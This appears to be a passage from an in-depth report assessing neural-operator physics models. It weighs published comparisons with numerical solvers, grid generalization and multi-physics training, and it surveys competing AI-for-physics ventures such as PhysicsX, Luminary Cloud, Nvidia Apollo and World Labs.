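McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the results with stronger solvers. In seven of them, the solver outperformed the network, in two cases by a factor of a thousand. The Fourier neural operator was one of the three networks that still did better, but its advantage fell from a factor of a thousand to a factor of seven. The stronger solver needed to divide the square into only 7 by 7 cells because it described the flow inside each one with a quadratic formula instead of a single value.

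They also found signs that researchers don't publish their failures. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 reported only positive results, 12 reported both positive and negative results, and none reported only negative results. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform solvers, 80% mentioned efficiency in the abstract, compared with only 8% of 60 articles on a type of network that usually performs worse than solvers.

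The review includes only articles collected up to April 2023 on equations related to fluids, and it leaves out weather and flow through rock. Deciding which solvers count as efficient also required judgement. The 79% failure rate therefore may not apply to heat in a computer chip. It is still a good reason to distrust any speed-up reported without the solver's grid size and error, including the 100,000 times on Anandkumar's 2024 slides.

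### Fairer comparisons

*Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) gives the best answer so far to this criticism. Andrew Stuart co-wrote the 2020 paper, so he is not hostile to the method. He and Huang compared an improved Fourier neural operator with well-chosen solvers on three problems. They did not count the resources used in training, which favours the network. On all three problems, the network was faster at low to moderate accuracy, but the solver was the better choice at high accuracy.

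One problem was to find the pressure of a fluid seeping through a patchwork of two materials, one ten times as permeable as the other. The network's error ranged from about 10% down to 0.5%, where it levelled off. Increasing the training examples from 1,000 to 8,000 reduced the error from 0.92% to 0.49%, and on that trend, halving it again would take about ten times as much data. A much larger network reduced the error only to 0.47%. The solver could reach a much lower error by using a finer grid.

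The network did more arithmetic than the solver on this problem but was still faster, because its calculations suit graphics chips well. Part of that advantage comes from the set-up, because the solver ran on a single processor core and the network's largest gains came on a graphics chip.

The comparison was fairer on the second problem, a chaotic two-dimensional fluid much like the one from 2020, because both methods could use a graphics chip. The network was about ten times faster at similar errors because it jumps a whole unit of time at once, while the solver has to take many small time steps in sequence. However, the network's errors accumulated over 30 jumps, and training it on longer sequences only slowed the accumulation.

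The third problem is the closest to what Accelerated Understanding wants to sell. The network had to predict the air pressure on the surface of a car from the car's shape, after training on 4,000 simulated designs. Huang and Stuart ran OpenFOAM, a solver that is common in industry, at several levels of detail:

| OpenFOAM grid | Iterations | Processor cores | Time | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
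| 22.4 million cells | 2,000 | 256 | 31 minutes | 12.1% |
| 3.0 million cells | 1,000 | 32 | 15 minutes | 18.2% |
| 0.44 million cells | 1,000 | 4 | 9 minutes | 25.9% |

The network's average error was 12.0% with about 40,000 points on the car's surface and 13.5% with 10,000. It was about as accurate as the solver's most compute-intensive run and took much less time, partly because it predicted only the pressure on the surface and not the air around the car. The errors are not strictly comparable, because Huang and Stuart measured the solver's error on six cars against their own longest simulations, and the network's against a published data set that contains some inconsistencies. Both errors are also relative to simulations, and wind-tunnel measurements might differ.

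An average error of 12% would be fine for sorting a hundred rough designs, but some predictions were much worse. The network did worst on a tall car with strong pressure changes over its bonnet. As with chip layouts, a search for the best shape could easily pick one whose prediction was badly wrong, and the network would give no warning. Huang and Stuart want networks to flag doubtful predictions so that a solver can check them.

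*FD-Bench* (2025) is more favourable. In its tests on fluids, the Fourier neural operator was faster than solvers on coarse grids and made smaller errors over long predictions. Comparing against coarse grids is a clear improvement on the older practice. But the paper describes these solvers as finite-difference in one place and pseudo-spectral in another. The result would mean much more if they were pseudo-spectral, because for smooth flows those solvers are usually far more accurate than finite-difference ones on the same grid.

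Together, these studies suggest a realistic speed-up of around ten times, with errors of a few percent, for a network already trained for the problem. Accelerated Understanding could do much better on problems where solvers are slow, such as those with several kinds of physics acting at once, though none of these three problems was of that kind. But its customers would need to see the network and the solver compared at equal accuracy, and they will probably still need a solver for the final check.

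### Finer grids than in training

The company's largest reported query was five times the size of its largest training sample. Li and colleagues were the first to report that a Fourier neural operator can work at sizes it wasn't trained on. They trained a network on flows with a 64 by 64 grid and 20 time steps, then ran it on a 256 by 256 grid with 80 time steps. They published an example in which the predicted flow closely resembles the true one.

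Li and colleagues' paper also contains graphs in which the error stays level as the grid becomes finer. These come from a different experiment, in which each network was trained and tested on the same grid, so the graphs do not show whether a trained network stays accurate when moved to a new grid.

Sakarvadia and colleagues found that it often fails. They separately tested two abilities that a finer grid requires. In one set of tests, they kept the detail in the data fixed and changed only the number of grid points, so the network had nothing new to learn. In another, they kept the grid fixed and added finer detail. The networks failed both. For example, a network trained on 16 by 16 points with no fine ripples produced false ripples on every other grid.

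The damage varied a lot between problems. The paper reports that, across the grids tested, the error changed by a factor of ten for a turbulent fluid, by a factor of two for Burgers' equation (a simple one-dimensional fluid model) and hardly at all for seepage through rock. Even there, the network's predictions on the finest grid had visible stripes, which an engineer who checked only the average error could miss.

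The mathematics of Subedi and Tewari helps explain the pattern. Their guarantee for smooth outputs, mentioned earlier, comes with a formula. In one dimension, if the true answer and the network's answer never change by more than c per unit of distance, and the training grid has N points per unit, then

error on the finer grid ≤ 2 × (error on the training grid) + 8c²/N²,

where both errors are average squares. With N = 100 and c = 1, the extra term is 0.0008, which is negligible for outputs of around 1. With c = 50, as near a steep front, it is 2, and the guarantee is useless. The true error may be far smaller than that, but nothing in the theorem rules out a large one.

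The extra term depends on the training grid, not on how fine the final grid is. If the company wants its model to be reliable at 5 trillion points, the formula suggests it should focus on making the training grids fine enough, after which moving to a finer grid is fairly safe. Subedi and Tewari point out that pressure in seepage problems usually meets the smoothness condition, which is consistent with the small variation Sakarvadia and colleagues measured in those problems.

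Training on several grids at once helps, but mainly on those grids. When Sakarvadia and colleagues mixed data from two grids, the network improved on those two but not consistently on the others. It worked well on all four of their grids only after training on all four. So training on several resolutions, as the founders say they do, should give good results at each of those resolutions. There is less reason to expect good results for queries finer than all of them.

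### Several kinds of physics in one model

Accelerated Understanding's other central claim is that learning several kinds of physics makes a model better at each. Most published tests of this claim use Transformers, the design the company rejects. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) notes that such models mostly use Transformers, and gives Poseidon and Walrus, Polymathic AI's fluid model, as examples.

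Michael McCabe, the lead developer of Walrus, told the Simons Foundation that the model could help scientists who encounter physics that is unfamiliar in their own field, because another field may have been handling it for years. It could also save them from trying out many specialised models. Walrus covers 63 kinds of measured quantity, from density to pressure. The Simons Foundation article gives no error figures, so it offers less support for the model's performance than for the idea behind it.

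In *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer called GPhyT on 1.8 terabytes of two-dimensional simulations, including shock waves, heat convection and two fluids moving through porous material. The model received no equations and had to infer the kind of physics at work from four successive snapshots.

GPhyT was compared with a U-Net and three earlier multi-physics Transformers (Poseidon, DPOT and MPP), all given the same training. Anandkumar is a co-author of DPOT, and McCabe led the work on MPP before Walrus. GPhyT had the lowest error overall when predicting one step ahead, and DPOT came second with seven times as much. The plain U-Net beat both Poseidon and MPP, so training on many kinds of physics doesn't guarantee that a specialised design will beat a simple one.

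Wiesner and colleagues then tried kinds of physics that were not in the training data, such as supersonic flow around an obstacle. GPhyT was the only model whose long predictions for these systems stayed more accurate than guessing the average value everywhere. That is impressive for a model without any further training, but the researchers write that no model they tested could replace numerical solvers, and that practical use would require accuracy and stability to improve by orders of magnitude.

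GPhyT's success also doesn't show that mixing kinds of physics helped, because its main rivals were trained on the same mixture. Testing the company's claim would require training the same network on shock waves alone and seeing whether it predicts them better or worse. Wiesner and colleagues do mention that earlier groups found multi-physics models more accurate than single-physics ones, but those groups trained their models further on each new task.

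*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of this. It examined GPhyT, Poseidon, DPOT, MPP and a fifth model, MORPH, on eight equations. For each model, it compared a version that started from scratch with one of the same size that had already trained on its developers' broad collection of physics data. The broad training made the final result worse in 15 of the 40 combinations of model and equation. On average, it increased the error by 2.3%.

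Earlier training reduced Poseidon's error by 38% on one fluid test but tripled it on an equation for how a population spreads. That equation was the easiest for most of the models, so a tripled error there can still be small. Earlier training made MPP worse on six of the eight equations. Using larger models didn't reliably help. The largest version was the best in 23 of the 40 cases, but a quarter of the medium and large versions did worse than the small one.

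Chu and colleagues also changed the time between snapshots, so that the physics appeared to run faster or slower than anything in training. The average error rose from about 22% to 43%. It rose much less, to 29%, when the starting conditions were simpler or more complex than those in training. An engineer who uses a model trained on millisecond data to simulate a chip on a microsecond timescale could run into the same problem, unless the company has trained for it.

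Two smaller experiments gave conflicting results on whether earlier training helps with a new family of equations. In *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* (2026), a network first trained on related equations had an error of 0.186 on a new family, about twice the 0.094 of a network trained from scratch. But it had learned only four families beforehand, and the paper warns against applying the result to much larger and more varied models. In *HotPOT* (2026), earlier training reduced errors in all eight comparisons on a family of wave equations, by between 0.6% and 16.4%.

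The difference may come from how much of the model the equations have to share. HotPOT is a Transformer with a common part that reads the system's recent history and a separate part for each equation that predicts what comes next, so a new equation needs a new part. In Poseidon and the other models that Chu and colleagues tested, the equations share much more of the model.

Sharing too much of a network between equations can hurt because different equations treat the same pattern differently. On the ring in the earlier example, heat flow reduces a wave of frequency 3 to about 41% of its height in one unit of time, while a steady wind moves the same wave around the ring without changing its height. A network that has learned to shrink such waves has to unlearn this for the wind or distinguish the two cases. *Eradicating Negative Transfer in Multi-Physics Foundation Models via Sparse Mixture-of-Experts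 Routing* (2026) describes how one physical mechanism can overwrite another in this way when every equation uses the whole network, and proposes sending each input through only some of the network's parts.

Accelerated Understanding could do something similar and still sell customers a single model, but nobody outside the company knows whether it does. Mixed training may improve results, as the founders claim, since HotPOT found gains too. But published results are inconsistent enough that the founders need to show figures for each kind of physics. Their model is reportedly far larger than these academic ones and doesn't use a standard Transformer, so it might avoid some of these failures or have others.

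### Weather forecasts

Anandkumar's networks have come closest to routine use in weather forecasting. Her team built FourCastNet, an open-source forecasting model, within about a year, despite scepticism from weather experts. The host of the Latent Space podcast calls it competitive with the best physics-based simulations and says anyone can now make accurate short-range forecasts on a consumer graphics chip, but gives no scores. A proper comparison would start both kinds of forecast from the same past dates and measure their daily errors against the actual weather. It would score each quantity separately, because a model can predict temperature well and heavy rain badly.

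FourCastNet 3 adapts the Fourier neural operator to a sphere. A degree of longitude at 80 degrees north is only about 17% as wide as at the equator, so a model that treats the map as a flat grid distorts the weather near the poles, and its errors can grow until the forecast breaks down. FourCastNet 3 instead uses spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns defined on a sphere. Latent Space reports that this keeps it stable for months rather than days.

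A stable model is not necessarily accurate, however. It could produce realistic weather for next March without getting any particular day right, and no forecaster can predict a particular day's weather that far ahead. Stability still helps in estimating how often something might happen.

Business Standard writes that Anandkumar's algorithms have forecast weather thousands of times faster than traditional methods. This speed is useful because forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points to see how likely each outcome is. If a dangerous storm has a 1% chance of forming, 50 runs will miss it about 60% of the time, while about 50 of 5,000 runs should contain it. A fast model could therefore give a better warning than a slow one that is slightly more accurate.

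Business Standard also reports that weather agencies can predict natural disasters faster with her model, but the only agency identified so far is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on her 2024 slides. Neither source makes clear whether "in use" means that official forecasts depend on the model, which would be much stronger evidence, or only that staff run it alongside the official forecast to see how it does.

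Even the weaker reading would be a real achievement, because the model would be forecasting new weather every day rather than running on a test set its makers had chosen. Success with weather would be weaker evidence about how a model would perform on chips or geothermal wells. Weather services have decades of archived data covering the whole planet, and FourCastNet 3 has the shape of the Earth built into it. A general model lacks most of that help unless its developers add an equivalent for each industry.

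### The catheter

The catheter is the clearest case of a design that went from simulation to a physical test. Bacteria can travel up a catheter, against the flow, and cause an infection. Anandkumar told Business Standard that her team used simulation to choose a pattern of triangular shapes inside the tube to prevent this. She said that when they printed and tested the design, it reduced bacterial contamination a hundredfold.

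The team measured this in the laboratory, on the printed tube. Business Standard doesn't report what they counted, for how long, or which catheter they used for comparison, all of which affect the number. A hundredfold reduction in bacteria also doesn't necessarily mean a hundredfold reduction in infections. If the bacteria that got through doubled every half hour, they would make up a hundredfold difference in about three hours and 20 minutes, and a patient may need a catheter for days. The shapes would keep working all that time, so the benefit could be larger than this calculation suggests, but only a trial in patients could show how large.

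The result is still quite strong evidence for the method, because the network picked a design that worked in a real tube, which is a harder test than matching a solver's results. It doesn't show that a neural operator was necessary, since a team with enough computing time could have searched the same shapes with a conventional solver. The main benefit was probably that the team could try more shapes.

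Accelerated Understanding hopes to let chip designers work the same way, using one general model instead of a network trained for one tube. The catheter team could print a plastic tube cheaply and quickly, so a bad prediction would have wasted little time or money. But a chip company that manufactures a bad design can lose months.

### Fusion

In a fusion reactor, magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Sometimes the plasma suddenly escapes control, releasing heat and forces that can damage the machine. Operators want to predict these disruptions early enough to prevent or soften them. Latent Space reports that Anandkumar's work on this needed only a few thousand samples and that the network is a million times faster than traditional simulation.

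A simulation that takes an hour is useless during an experiment that lasts seconds, but a network a million times faster would finish in 3.6 milliseconds. The millionfold figure is a comparison with a simulation, though, so it needs the same caution as the older speed-ups. McGreivy and Hakim's review includes a millionfold claim for magnetohydrodynamics, the equations for fluids that conduct electricity, such as plasma. They rejected that comparison because the two methods were not equally accurate. This may be the same result that Latent Space reports, although Latent Space doesn't identify the study.

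The small number of samples is encouraging for a company that wants to serve fields with little data, but some problems need many more. With 1,000 examples, the error on the chaotic fluid in the 2020 paper was 16%, and halving it took 10,000 examples.

Latent Space doesn't specify whether the samples came from simulations or a real reactor, and doesn't mention any reactor that uses the network in its control system. To use it that way, operators would need to know how many disruptions it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 experiments end in a disruption, and the network catches 90% of them but raises false alarms in 5% of the rest. It would give 45 correct warnings and about 48 false ones, so operators would stop a healthy plasma more often than a dangerous one.

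## Other ventures building AI for the physical world

Accelerated Understanding has many well-funded competitors, but few do quite the same thing. Some predict what a camera would see, while others predict the temperature or stress inside a machine. They also differ in where they get their data and who pays for the result. An overheating chip is a good problem for comparing them because chips are one of Anandkumar's first markets and several of the other companies also work on heat.

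Many AI chips now consist of several layers of silicon. Siemens' *Key Thermal Advances Driving Next-Gen AI Chip Design in 2026* explains that stacking creates intense hot spots and traps heat in the layers far from the heat sink. Suppose a stack uses 500 watts, its coolant is at 30 degrees, and each watt warms the stack by 0.1 degrees on average. The stack's average temperature is then 80 degrees. If a busy circuit in the lowest layer is 28 degrees hotter than that, it reaches 108 degrees, which is above the chip's reliable limit of 95.

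The engineers could improve the cooling of the whole stack, so that each watt warms it by only 0.074 degrees, or spread the heat from the busy circuit, so that the circuit is only 15 degrees hotter than the average. In an interview with Siemens, a researcher at imec, a Belgian chip research centre, mentioned tiny channels of coolant inside the silicon for the first, and layers of diamond or another heat-spreading material for the second.

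### World models

A video shows how surfaces look and move, but not pressures, stresses or anything inside a solid object. A model that learns from video can therefore be wrong about the physics without anyone noticing. A ball dropped from one metre lands after 0.45 seconds. If a generated video shows it landing after 0.5 seconds, most viewers will accept it, even though gravity in that video is 18% too weak.

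Video also has advantages, because it is abundant and shows things that are hard to describe with equations, such as a hand folding a shirt. Oreskovic (2026) writes in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* that many people in the industry think AI will need to understand how objects move before it can run humanoid robots. A robot that folds shirts has to predict roughly how the cloth will fall, but not the stress in every thread.

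Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, launched AMI Labs in March 2026 to build world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion. LeCun prefers a method called joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network turns each video frame into a list of numbers that describes it, and a second uses that list to predict the next frame's list, rather than every pixel. In a video of a car passing a tree, the lists can include the car's position and leave out the unpredictable fluttering of the leaves. Designers have to prevent the first network from giving every frame the same list, which would make the second network's predictions always correct but useless.

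According to Tech Times, papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported this training target but found that current models are still brittle. A network that ignores details like the leaves might also miss a chip's hot spot.

In July LeCun explained why he considers large language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). A toddler who has never read a word knows that an unsupported cup will fall. That is a good reason to think text isn't the only way to learn physics, but a weaker reason to call language models a dead end, particularly since OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from its AI, covering 17 fields, in October 2026 (机器之心, *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了*, 2026).

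Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded World Labs in 2024, makes the more modest and defensible claim that "language alone isn’t sufficient for model development." Her company's main model, Atlas, generates and simulates three-dimensional environments from very little input, according to gen-ai.news' *AMD Acquires World Labs for $8.2 Billion, Bringing Fei-Fei Li Onboard* (2026). World Labs has since released Atlas to developers, according to the newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*, and on 5 November it showed a version that runs in real time.

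By then World Labs had agreed to sell itself to the chip designer AMD for $8.2 billion in shares, about eight times what it had raised. World Labs (2026) expects the sale to close by the end of the year. The price is only weak evidence of demand for Atlas, because AMD also gets Li as its chief scientist and a research team that can help it design chips for new kinds of AI. AMD may value them more than the product.

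AMI Labs and World Labs have disclosed little about paying customers. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes an AMI Labs vice president who said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase". AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships, and has named the medical-software company Nabla as a partner. World Labs' demonstrations include game environments, film effects and robotics.

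Today's world models would do little for the overheating chip, because a camera cannot see its lowest layer and even a thermal camera records only the surface. AMI's method could in principle learn from the chip's temperature sensors and predict their readings a few seconds ahead, giving the chip time to slow down. That would protect the chip but wouldn't help anyone redesign it.

### Engineering simulation

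Nvidia, PhysicsX and Luminary Cloud are much closer competitors. Their models predict physical fields, usually for one kind of product at a time, and engineers use them alongside their existing design software.

Nvidia announced its Apollo models in November 2025. *One Giant Leap for AI Physics* (Costa, 2025) describes a family of open models for fields from chip design to nuclear fusion, with reference workflows for adapting them. At the time, the models were "coming soon". Some use neural operators, so Anandkumar's former employer is offering a version of her technology as an open model. Huang, who encouraged her to pursue it, has since resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

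Costa names Applied Materials, KLA, Siemens and Synopsys among the companies that intend to use Apollo. Their plans show interest, but not what anyone would pay for such a model. Nvidia can presumably afford to give the models away because the companies that use them need a lot of its chips. A start-up that sells only a physics model has to make it enough better than Apollo to justify the price.

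Nvidia has also published detailed instructions for training such models. NVIDIA (2026) describes two ways to train a structural mechanics network that predicts a crash one moment at a time. The first gives the network the correct state of the car before each step. This takes fewer computing resources, but in actual use the network has to start from its own previous prediction, so small errors build up. The second trains the network on whole sequences of its own predictions, so it learns to correct its mistakes, but this takes more computing resources. Nvidia tested the recipe on a car body with about 400,000 points.

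Nabian, Chavare and colleagues (2026) found in *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* that such networks capture a car's overall deformation with a tiny fraction of the computation a solver needs, though not yet with its full accuracy. Luminary claims greater accuracy for the crash model it released in April 2026, putting its error at under 3%, according to DEVELOP3D's *Luminary launches Shift-Crash, AI for full-vehicle crash prediction*. The model runs in seconds, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a conventional simulation.

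Luminary trained Shift-Crash on 5,000 simulated crashes, all based on the 2010 Toyota Yaris. At 10 hours each, these would take one computing cluster nearly six years, although Luminary's own solver may be faster. The company says each new car will need fewer simulations because the model carries over what it has learned. The business depends on this, since no car maker would run 5,000 simulations to train a model that saves it from running 200. The 3% figure would be more convincing if it came from a different type of vehicle, such as a van or a sports car.

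Tegler (2026) reports in *Physics AI Models Have Potential to Speed Weapon Development* that Luminary's other products include models for combat aircraft, submarines and pumps. According to Onshape, engineers who use its design program can import their shapes into Luminary's software. Luminary raised $72 million in its Series B in September 2025. Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm for lead investor N47, lists Nvidia's venture arm among the participants. N47 names Joby Aviation, Piper Aircraft and Trek Bikes as Luminary customers.

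PhysicsX, a London company founded by two former Formula 1 engineers, has raised far more. *PhysicsX raises $300M at $2.4bn for AI physics simulation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Singaporean state investor Temasek led the company's latest round in June, and that the company is growing fastest in hardware for AI data centres. *AI scale-up PhysicsX comes to Singapore with ambition to accelerate industrial innovation* (Subhani, 2026) puts its total funding at about $500 million. PhysicsX's partners include the car maker Audi, the miner Rio Tinto and the aerospace company Leonardo.

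The chief executive, Jacomo Corbo, told Subhani that aerospace and defence are the company's largest sectors, followed by semiconductors, where it works mostly with makers of manufacturing equipment. He tells customers "you don’t have to move off the tools that you use". This is probably a big part of the appeal, because a manufacturer may have decades of designs in its existing software and many engineers who know how to use it.

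Prometheus is worth about 17 times as much as PhysicsX, but PhysicsX has named far more companies that work with it, and Accelerated Understanding has named none.

For the overheating chip, these companies could supply a fast model of one particular stack. Luminary Cloud's *SHIFT* describes the company's usual process as simulating the customer's kind of design, fine-tuning an existing model on those simulations and then using it for predictions. The engineers could simulate a few thousand arrangements of circuits and cooling channels, train the model on the results, and use it to rank a million others. Luminary's existing models are for vehicles and pumps, so Apollo's electrothermal models would be a more natural starting point.

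A smaller company, Vinci4D, already sells to hardware engineers. *Simulation gets faster with Vinci4D's physics-driven AI* (Albertson, 2026) reports that these engineers can test design changes in a day. That is slower than the "seconds" others advertise, but the figures may not cover the same work, because a prediction can take seconds after an engineer has spent a week preparing the model.

### Laboratories as a source of data

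Periodic Labs wants to learn from experiments instead of simulations. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, founded it with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a materials researcher from Google DeepMind. The company launched in September 2025 with $300 million from investors including Nvidia and Bezos, who also backs Project Prometheus.

In an automated laboratory, an AI system proposes a material and a recipe, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and instruments measure the product. The system then uses the measurements to help choose the next experiment. Failed experiments are useful too, but scientists seldom publish them, so a model that relies only on the literature is trained mostly on recipes that worked.

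In October 2026, Fedus argued that AI should move on from mathematics to the laboratory, 机器之心 reported. This is difficult because a computer can verify a formal proof, but somebody has to make a new alloy to find out how well it conducts heat. A laboratory that did 50 experiments a day would produce about 18,000 results in a year, far fewer data points than a single simulation contains.

Experiments are still necessary because ideas that look good on a computer often fail earlier than expected. A benchmark built by the start-up Discovered Materials produced more than 500 candidate chip materials that passed computer screening. A grader judged only one recipe plausible enough to try in a laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August*. Nobody made the others, so some of them might have worked.

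Periodic said in its launch announcement that it was working on a problem very like the overheating chip. It was training AI agents to interpret experimental data for an unnamed semiconductor manufacturer that had trouble getting heat out of its chips. For the stack, such a laboratory could measure how well a thin diamond layer conducts heat, or find a material that conducts it better. The engineers would still need a simulation to find the best circuit layout, though they could put the measured value into it.

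### Agents that run conventional solvers

Customers may not need a physics model at all. Language-model agents can write code and operate software, so one could run a numerical solver much as an engineer does. *Real-world grounding in agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that plan, use tools and carry out multi-step tasks in factories and warehouses. Dastin mentions that various companies already design chips with the help of AI that writes programs and reasons in text.

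The best argument for this approach is that computing is often not the slowest part. Before a conventional simulation can start, engineers have to clean up the geometry, divide it into a mesh and configure the solver, which can take weeks, according to Power Systems Design. A detailed simulation of air flowing through a heat sink can then take days. If the preparation takes ten days and the computing two, a neural operator that computes the answer instantly but needs the same preparation would reduce the total from twelve days to ten. An agent that does the preparation in an hour and then runs the old solver would reduce it to about two.

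The agent's answer would also be easier to trust, because engineers know how established solvers behave and can repeat a run on a finer grid to see whether the answer changes. They already use such software for cooling. Siemens describes engineers using its program Simcenter Flotherm to study an air-cooled heat sink and a liquid-cooled alternative. An agent could set up the overheating stack in a similar program and try both the cooling channels and the diamond layer.

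The argument weakens when a company wants to search many designs. At two days each, 1,000 detailed simulations would take one cluster about five and a half years, and the agent's quick preparation would hardly matter. Testing most designs on a coarse grid and only the best ten in detail would cut this to 20 days plus the coarse runs. That may be enough for many customers, but a neural operator could search far more designs in the same time.

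Agents also make mistakes that a solver cannot catch. If an agent enters the coolant's temperature as 20 degrees instead of 30, the solver will calculate accurately from the wrong input, and the chip will run 10 degrees hotter than expected. An experienced engineer might notice the mistake, though engineers make it too.

Physical Superintelligence (2026), a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, promised in its launch announcement a laboratory of AI agents, or "virtual physicists", that would discover new laws of the universe. Designing a chip that runs cooler is a much smaller job, and the physical laws it depends on are mostly known.

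Accelerated Understanding could still have customers if agents become good at engineering. An agent could use the company's physics model to search a million layouts, then check the best one with a solver. But agents could also generate simulations and train a small specialised network whenever they needed one, which would leave much less reason to pay for a general model.

### One model or many

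Car makers have a good reason to prefer specialised models, because their own data is valuable. BMW is training one for crash simulation with the French AI company Mistral. Franz Decker, BMW's chief information officer, says in BMW Group's *AI in crash simulations* that the model draws on the company's engineering data sets. A model built on decades of BMW's crash data could give the company an advantage that competitors can't buy, whereas giving the same data to a supplier for a shared model would help those competitors.

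Specialised models can also be smaller, and their makers can test them thoroughly on the one job they have to do.

The case for a general model is stronger when several kinds of physics affect one another. In the overheating stack, electric current heats the silicon, and the layers expand by different amounts, which can crack the joints between them. The heat also changes how easily the coolant flows. Engineers who use a separate model for each process have to pass results back and forth between the models until the results are consistent. One model could learn the whole system if its training included these processes acting together, not only separately.

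General training might also reduce the data needed for a new product. *With a feel for physics, AI models simulate a wider range* (Shipps, 2026) describes GeoPT, an MIT method that first trains a network on simple virtual re-enactments of mechanical interactions in three dimensions. The network can then learn to simulate more efficiently and accurately how vehicles respond to wind or water. Each simulated crash takes 10 hours on a cluster, so if a similar first stage reduced the number Luminary needs from 5,000 to 500, it would save 45,000 hours.

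The two sides are more alike in practice than their marketing suggests. Luminary transfers knowledge from one car to the next, and GeoPT still learns the details of each task. They disagree mainly about how broad the first stage of training should be. Chu and colleagues found that broad training made the result worse in 15 of 40 cases, which suggests that broader training isn't always better, at least at the size of the models they tested.

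### Simulated or measured data

Simulations can cover machines that don't exist yet, and they give a value at every point, including places where no sensor would fit. Juan Alonso, Luminary's technology chief, told DefenseScoop that the internet doesn't contain enough data on the latest rocket thrusters to train a model. Northrop Grumman therefore trained a model on simulations of many thruster nozzles. Building and firing thousands of real nozzles would have been extremely expensive.

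But simulations can only be as good as their equations. IBM Research's *From atoms to chips* explains that some parts of the newest chips are several atoms thick, and that textbook equations cannot account for how these parts conduct heat. In a thick piece of silicon, atomic vibrations carry heat a certain distance before they scatter. In a very thin layer, they hit the surfaces first, so heat flows less easily.

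This could ruin a design for the overheating stack. Suppose the model predicts that a new layout will reach 95 degrees, including 6 degrees from heat crossing the thinnest layers. If those layers have only half the textbook conductivity, they add 12 degrees instead, and the hot spot reaches 101. A neural network trained on such simulations would repeat the error.

A few measurements can correct this. An engineer who reads 101 degrees on a test chip can adjust the value for the thin layers and rerun the simulations, or fine-tune the network on the measurements. Subhani writes that AI can be more accurate than traditional simulation because PhysicsX's models learn from operational data, which could well be true in a case like this.

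Measured data also has gaps. In *The most common failure isn't a bad model*, Isenberg (2026) interviewed Richard Ahlfeld, who founded the engineering-AI company Monolith and now leads physical AI at the cloud company CoreWeave. Ahlfeld explained that robots fail on data that was missing from their training, and discussed where synthetic data stops being credible. Factories have the same problem, because they record millions of normal hours and very few dangerous ones. Simulation may therefore be the only affordable way to give a model examples of overheating chips. It makes sense to simulate widely and measure where the equations are doubtful, which would leave room for both Periodic Labs and Accelerated Understanding.

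### Replacing solvers or speeding them up

Mistral (2026) says that solver methods haven't fundamentally changed in decades, and that engineers evaluate a handful of designs when they should be exploring thousands. Corbo expects AI to take over simulation across the whole engineering process. If they are right, companies will eventually use solvers for little except making training data.

Alonso is more cautious, although he sells a similar product. He told Aerospace America (2026) that Luminary's new models "are intended to complement simulation technology". This seems to describe current practice better, since networks still depend on solvers for training data and final checks.

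AI can also help inside the solver. Many solvers start with a rough guess at the answer and improve it repeatedly until it satisfies the equations closely enough. Costa says Synopsys starts some of these runs from a neural network's prediction instead. A poor prediction slows the run, but the solver still applies its usual test before it stops, so the final answer should be just as accurate.

The time saved by starting a solver from a neural network's guess depends on how accurate the answer has to be. Suppose each round of improvement removes 1% of the remaining error. A solver that starts with an error of 100% needs about 458 rounds to reduce it to 1%. If the network's guess has an error of 5%, the solver needs about 160. But to reach an error of 0.01%, it needs about 618 rounds instead of 916, which saves only about a third. Real solvers are less regular, and a good start can matter more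 in turbulent flows, where a solver given a bad guess may never converge.

Costa reports speed-ups of up to 500 times at Synopsys, but these come from graphics chips and AI together, so the good starting guess may account for only a small part. Applied Materials made parts of its own simulation software up to 35 times faster with Nvidia's graphics chips, apparently without a neural network. Such gains make it harder to justify replacing solvers. A company with a solver 35 times faster could run the two-day simulation of the overheating stack in less than an hour and a half, and might decide that this is fast enough.

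### The ventures compared

| Venture | Predicts | Learns from | Latest product or result | Funding | Named customers or partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | How a scene changes | Mainly video | No product yet | $1.03 billion | Nabla |
| World Labs | 3D environments | Images and video | Atlas in real time | About $1 billion, before $8.2 billion sale to AMD | AMD |
| Nvidia Apollo | Physical fields, by industry | Mainly simulations | Open models, announced 2025 | Nvidia's own | Siemens, Synopsys, KLA |
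| PhysicsX | Physical fields in products and factories | Simulations and operational data | Large physics models | About $500 million | Audi, Leonardo, Rio Tinto |
| Luminary Cloud | Physical fields, by product | Simulations | Shift-Crash | $72 million Series B; total undisclosed | Joby, Piper, Trek |
| Periodic Labs | Materials and their properties | Its own experiments | Agents for a chip maker | $300 million at launch | Undisclosed |
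| Prometheus | How designs perform and how to make them | Mostly simulations | Chip and radio designs, unpublished | $18.2 billion in announced rounds; about $14.5 billion by Bezos's count | Blue Origin |
| Accelerated Understanding | Many kinds of physical field | Simulations and equations | Query of 5 trillion data points | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
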